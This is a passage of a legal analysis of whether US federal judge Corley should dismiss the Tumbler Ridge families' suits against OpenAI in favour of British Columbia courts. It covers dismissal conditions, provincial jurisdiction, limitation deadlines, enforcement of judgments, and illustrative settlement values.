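In *Piper*, the manufacturers agreed to the first two. After the Bhopal gas leak, Judge Keenan required all four from Union Carbide, but the federal appeals court in New York removed two of them in 1987. It objected that Union Carbide had to follow American discovery rules while the Indian government did not, and it thought a promise to pay was unnecessary because New York already had a law for enforcing foreign judgments.

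The Ninth Circuit held in *Carijano* that a judge should impose conditions on a dismissal when there is good reason to doubt that the defendant will cooperate with the foreign court, but it does not require them in every case. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could cite OpenAI's long fight against the Ontario courts' jurisdiction and its challenge to the document order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, although a company is entitled to contest an order it believes is unlawful.

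In the passages of its motions that MLex and Weichel quoted, OpenAI does not offer to accept such conditions, although accepting them would be a small burden for the company compared with an American trial.

Access to employees would probably be the most valuable condition for the plaintiffs. They could ask Corley to require OpenAI to produce every reviewer who examined the account, which would avoid British Columbia's usual limit of one representative per company. They would also want a clause allowing them to return to San Francisco if OpenAI broke its promises or the Canadian court declined to hear the cases. Corley could not use conditions to make a British Columbia judge award California damages.

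### British Columbia's power over OpenAI

Without a promise from OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have to rely on British Columbia's *Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act* (2003). The Act gives the province's courts power over defendants who live there or accept the court's authority, and over disputes with a "real and substantial connection" to the province. Under section 10, a judge presumes such a connection if the claim concerns a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) committed in British Columbia or a business carried on there, among other circumstances.

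A company can commit a tort in a place where it has no staff. In *Moran v. Pyle* (1975), the Supreme Court of Canada let the family of George Moran, an electrician, sue in Saskatchewan after he died there removing a light bulb that Pyle had made in Ontario. The court reasoned that a manufacturer can expect to be sued where its dangerous product foreseeably injures someone. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could make the same argument about ChatGPT.

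The presumption about carrying on business can also cover online companies. British Columbia's Court of Appeal applied it to Google in 2015 because the company sold advertising to customers in the province, although it had no offices or servers there.

Under a more recent decision, the plaintiffs would have more to prove. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. Ware*, a proposed class action over short-term rentals, two Airbnb companies disputed the court's jurisdiction, and the judge had treated them as one. The Court of Appeal held that a plaintiff must establish a connection for each company separately, according to *Connections Matter* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Blakes. Airbnb, Inc. had to stay in the case because it had made contracts with guests in British Columbia. The court dismissed the claims against Airbnb Canada, which had only done marketing for other Airbnb companies.

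A judge would therefore have to examine the three OpenAI companies separately. OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, should be the easiest to keep in the case. A parent company could object that it merely owns shares in a business that serves Canadians. The plaintiffs could answer that its officers took part in the alleged decision. They would need a similar argument for Altman, who probably doesn't carry on a business in the province himself. So a promise to accept the court's authority would help the plaintiffs a lot with Altman but only a little with OpenAI OpCo.

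Blakes also describes a dispute between the province's privacy commissioner and Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet. The Court of Appeal upheld an order against Clearview and said that a company's physical location matters less for an internet business. The decision concerned a privacy statute, not injury claims, but it could hurt OpenAI in its own dispute with the commissioner. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the commissioner's demand for documents. That request does not mean OpenAI has accepted the court's power over the families' claims.

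The Act also lets British Columbia's Supreme Court accept a case transferred from a foreign court, but Corley has no power to transfer one there.

### How long would the plaintiffs have to sue again?

British Columbia's *Limitation Act* generally gives people two years to sue from the day they discovered, or should have discovered, their claim. The safest deadline for the adults is 10 February 2028, two years after the shooting. They could argue for a slightly later date because OpenAI's role became public only after the shooting.

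Children have much longer because the two years normally start on their 19th birthday, when they become adults in British Columbia. A 12-year-old therefore has until she turns 21. OpenAI could make the two years start earlier by sending a formal notice to the child's guardian and to the Public Guardian and Trustee, a provincial official who protects children's legal interests. The two-year period is also suspended for adults who cannot manage their own affairs, which could matter if Gebala's brain injury leaves her in that position. A parent's claim over a child's death is the parent's own, so it gets no extension.

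A lawsuit in California does not pause the time limit for suing in British Columbia. If Corley dismissed the cases in early 2027 and the plaintiffs appealed, the adults' time to sue in British Columbia could run out before the Ninth Circuit decided. In *Carijano*, more than two and a half years passed between the dismissal and the first appeal decision. A careful lawyer would file claims in British Columbia before February 2028 even while appealing. Plaintiffs there have 12 months after filing to serve the defendants, so the Canadian cases would not have to move forward right away. Gebala could also file again, because withdrawing a claim in British Columbia does not normally prevent someone from bringing it later.

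### Collecting a British Columbia judgment in California

A plaintiff who won in British Columbia might need to collect from OpenAI in California, which is fairly straightforward under the state's Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act. The plaintiff sues in a California court to have the judgment recognised, and the judge does not decide again who was at fault. A defendant can object that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over it, unless it agreed in advance to accept that court's authority or defended the case there without contesting jurisdiction.

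The statute does not cover fines and penalties, so OpenAI might refuse to pay a punitive award. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar objection in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016). A French court had ordered an American art editor to pay €2 million for breaking a copyright order, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was not a penalty under the statute because it was meant to protect a private person's rights. That reasoning would help a Tumbler Ridge plaintiff, though it does not settle whether Canadian punitive damages are penalties.

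OpenAI could also raise its free speech argument again at this stage. A California judge may refuse to recognise a judgment that conflicts with American public policy, which includes the First Amendment. An award over the failure to call the police would probably survive that challenge, but OpenAI could resist one that punished it for ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs would avoid much of this if Corley made OpenAI promise to pay any final judgment. An order to change OpenAI's safety rules would be harder to enforce, since the statute covers only money judgments.

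### What happens to cases after a forum dismissal?

The best-known evidence is still David Robertson's survey of plaintiffs' lawyers. *Forum Non Conveniens in America and England* (1987) reports on 85 dismissed cases, 55 about personal injuries and 30 about commercial disputes. Three of the 85 (about 3.5%) had gone to trial in a foreign court, one injury case and two commercial ones. Many of the other plaintiffs had given up or settled, often for much less than their lawyers thought the cases were worth in the United States.

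The trial figure doesn't prove that a dismissal effectively ends a claim, though critics of forum non conveniens often cite it as proof. In the mid-1980s only about one federal civil case in 20 reached trial, so the cases Robertson traced were not much less likely to be tried than ordinary American ones. The settlements are more worrying, but the estimates of what the cases had been worth came from lawyers who had just lost the argument about where to bring them. Some of the lawyers may also have lost touch with clients who hired foreign lawyers, and others did not reply to the survey.

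No later researcher seems to have repeated the survey on a larger scale, and most have studied the rulings instead. Christopher Whytock, in *The Evolving Forum Shopping System* (2011), found that federal judges granted roughly half of the forum non conveniens motions in the published decisions he examined. That rate indicates a defendant's chances of dismissal but does not measure what plaintiffs recover afterwards.

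In *Forum Non Conveniens and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2011), Whytock and Cassandra Burke Robertson argued that American judges are lenient about a foreign court's quality when they send a case there, but stricter when a plaintiff wins there and tries to enforce the judgment in the United States. A plaintiff can therefore end up with no remedy in either country. For example, the oil company Texaco persuaded New York judges to send a pollution case to Ecuador. A court there ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay billions of dollars. In 2014, a New York judge barred the plaintiffs from collecting in the United States because he found that their lawyers had won through fraud and bribery.

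A British Columbia judgment is very unlikely to meet that fate.

### Why the ruling changes what a settlement is worth

A plaintiff deciding whether to accept a settlement offer compares it with what a trial would probably bring. Suppose that each of the two hypothetical plaintiffs from the earlier comparison of damages has a 40% chance of proving OpenAI liable in either country, and that there is a 60% chance that Corley will keep the cases. These odds are invented. The figures leave out punitive damages and legal costs and are based on the assumption that a San Francisco court would apply California law to damages.

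| | Parent of a child who was killed | Child with a lifelong brain injury |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | C$490,000 | C$7.3 million |
| Corley keeps the case | C$810,000 | C$8.8 million |
| Corley dismisses it | C$10,000 | C$5 million |

The parent's claim is worth 81 times as much in San Francisco as in British Columbia, while the child's is worth less than twice as much. After a dismissal, OpenAI could offer the parent very little, knowing that few lawyers would take the case to trial. The child would still have a claim worth millions. If Corley kept the cases but applied British Columbia's damages rules, the parent's claim would still be worth only C$10,000.

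OpenAI might pay more than these amounts to avoid publicity or having its executives questioned, and the plaintiffs might accept less to avoid years of litigation. Both sides also have a reason to settle before Corley rules, since neither knows the outcome and each could lose heavily. But they had the same reason when mediation failed earlier in the year.

After another Canadian disaster, companies paid a large settlement without waiting for a trial. In July 2013 an oil train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Many of the families filed wrongful-death suits in Illinois, and the companies argued over where the cases should be heard. In 2015 courts in both countries approved a fund of roughly C$450 million from about 25 companies. More than C$100 million of it went to relatives of the dead, or over C$2 million for each person killed. The American lawsuits were only one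 source of pressure, because the railway was bankrupt and the other companies wanted protection from further claims. OpenAI is the only company the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing, so it has nobody to share the cost of any payout with unless it can bring the province into the case.
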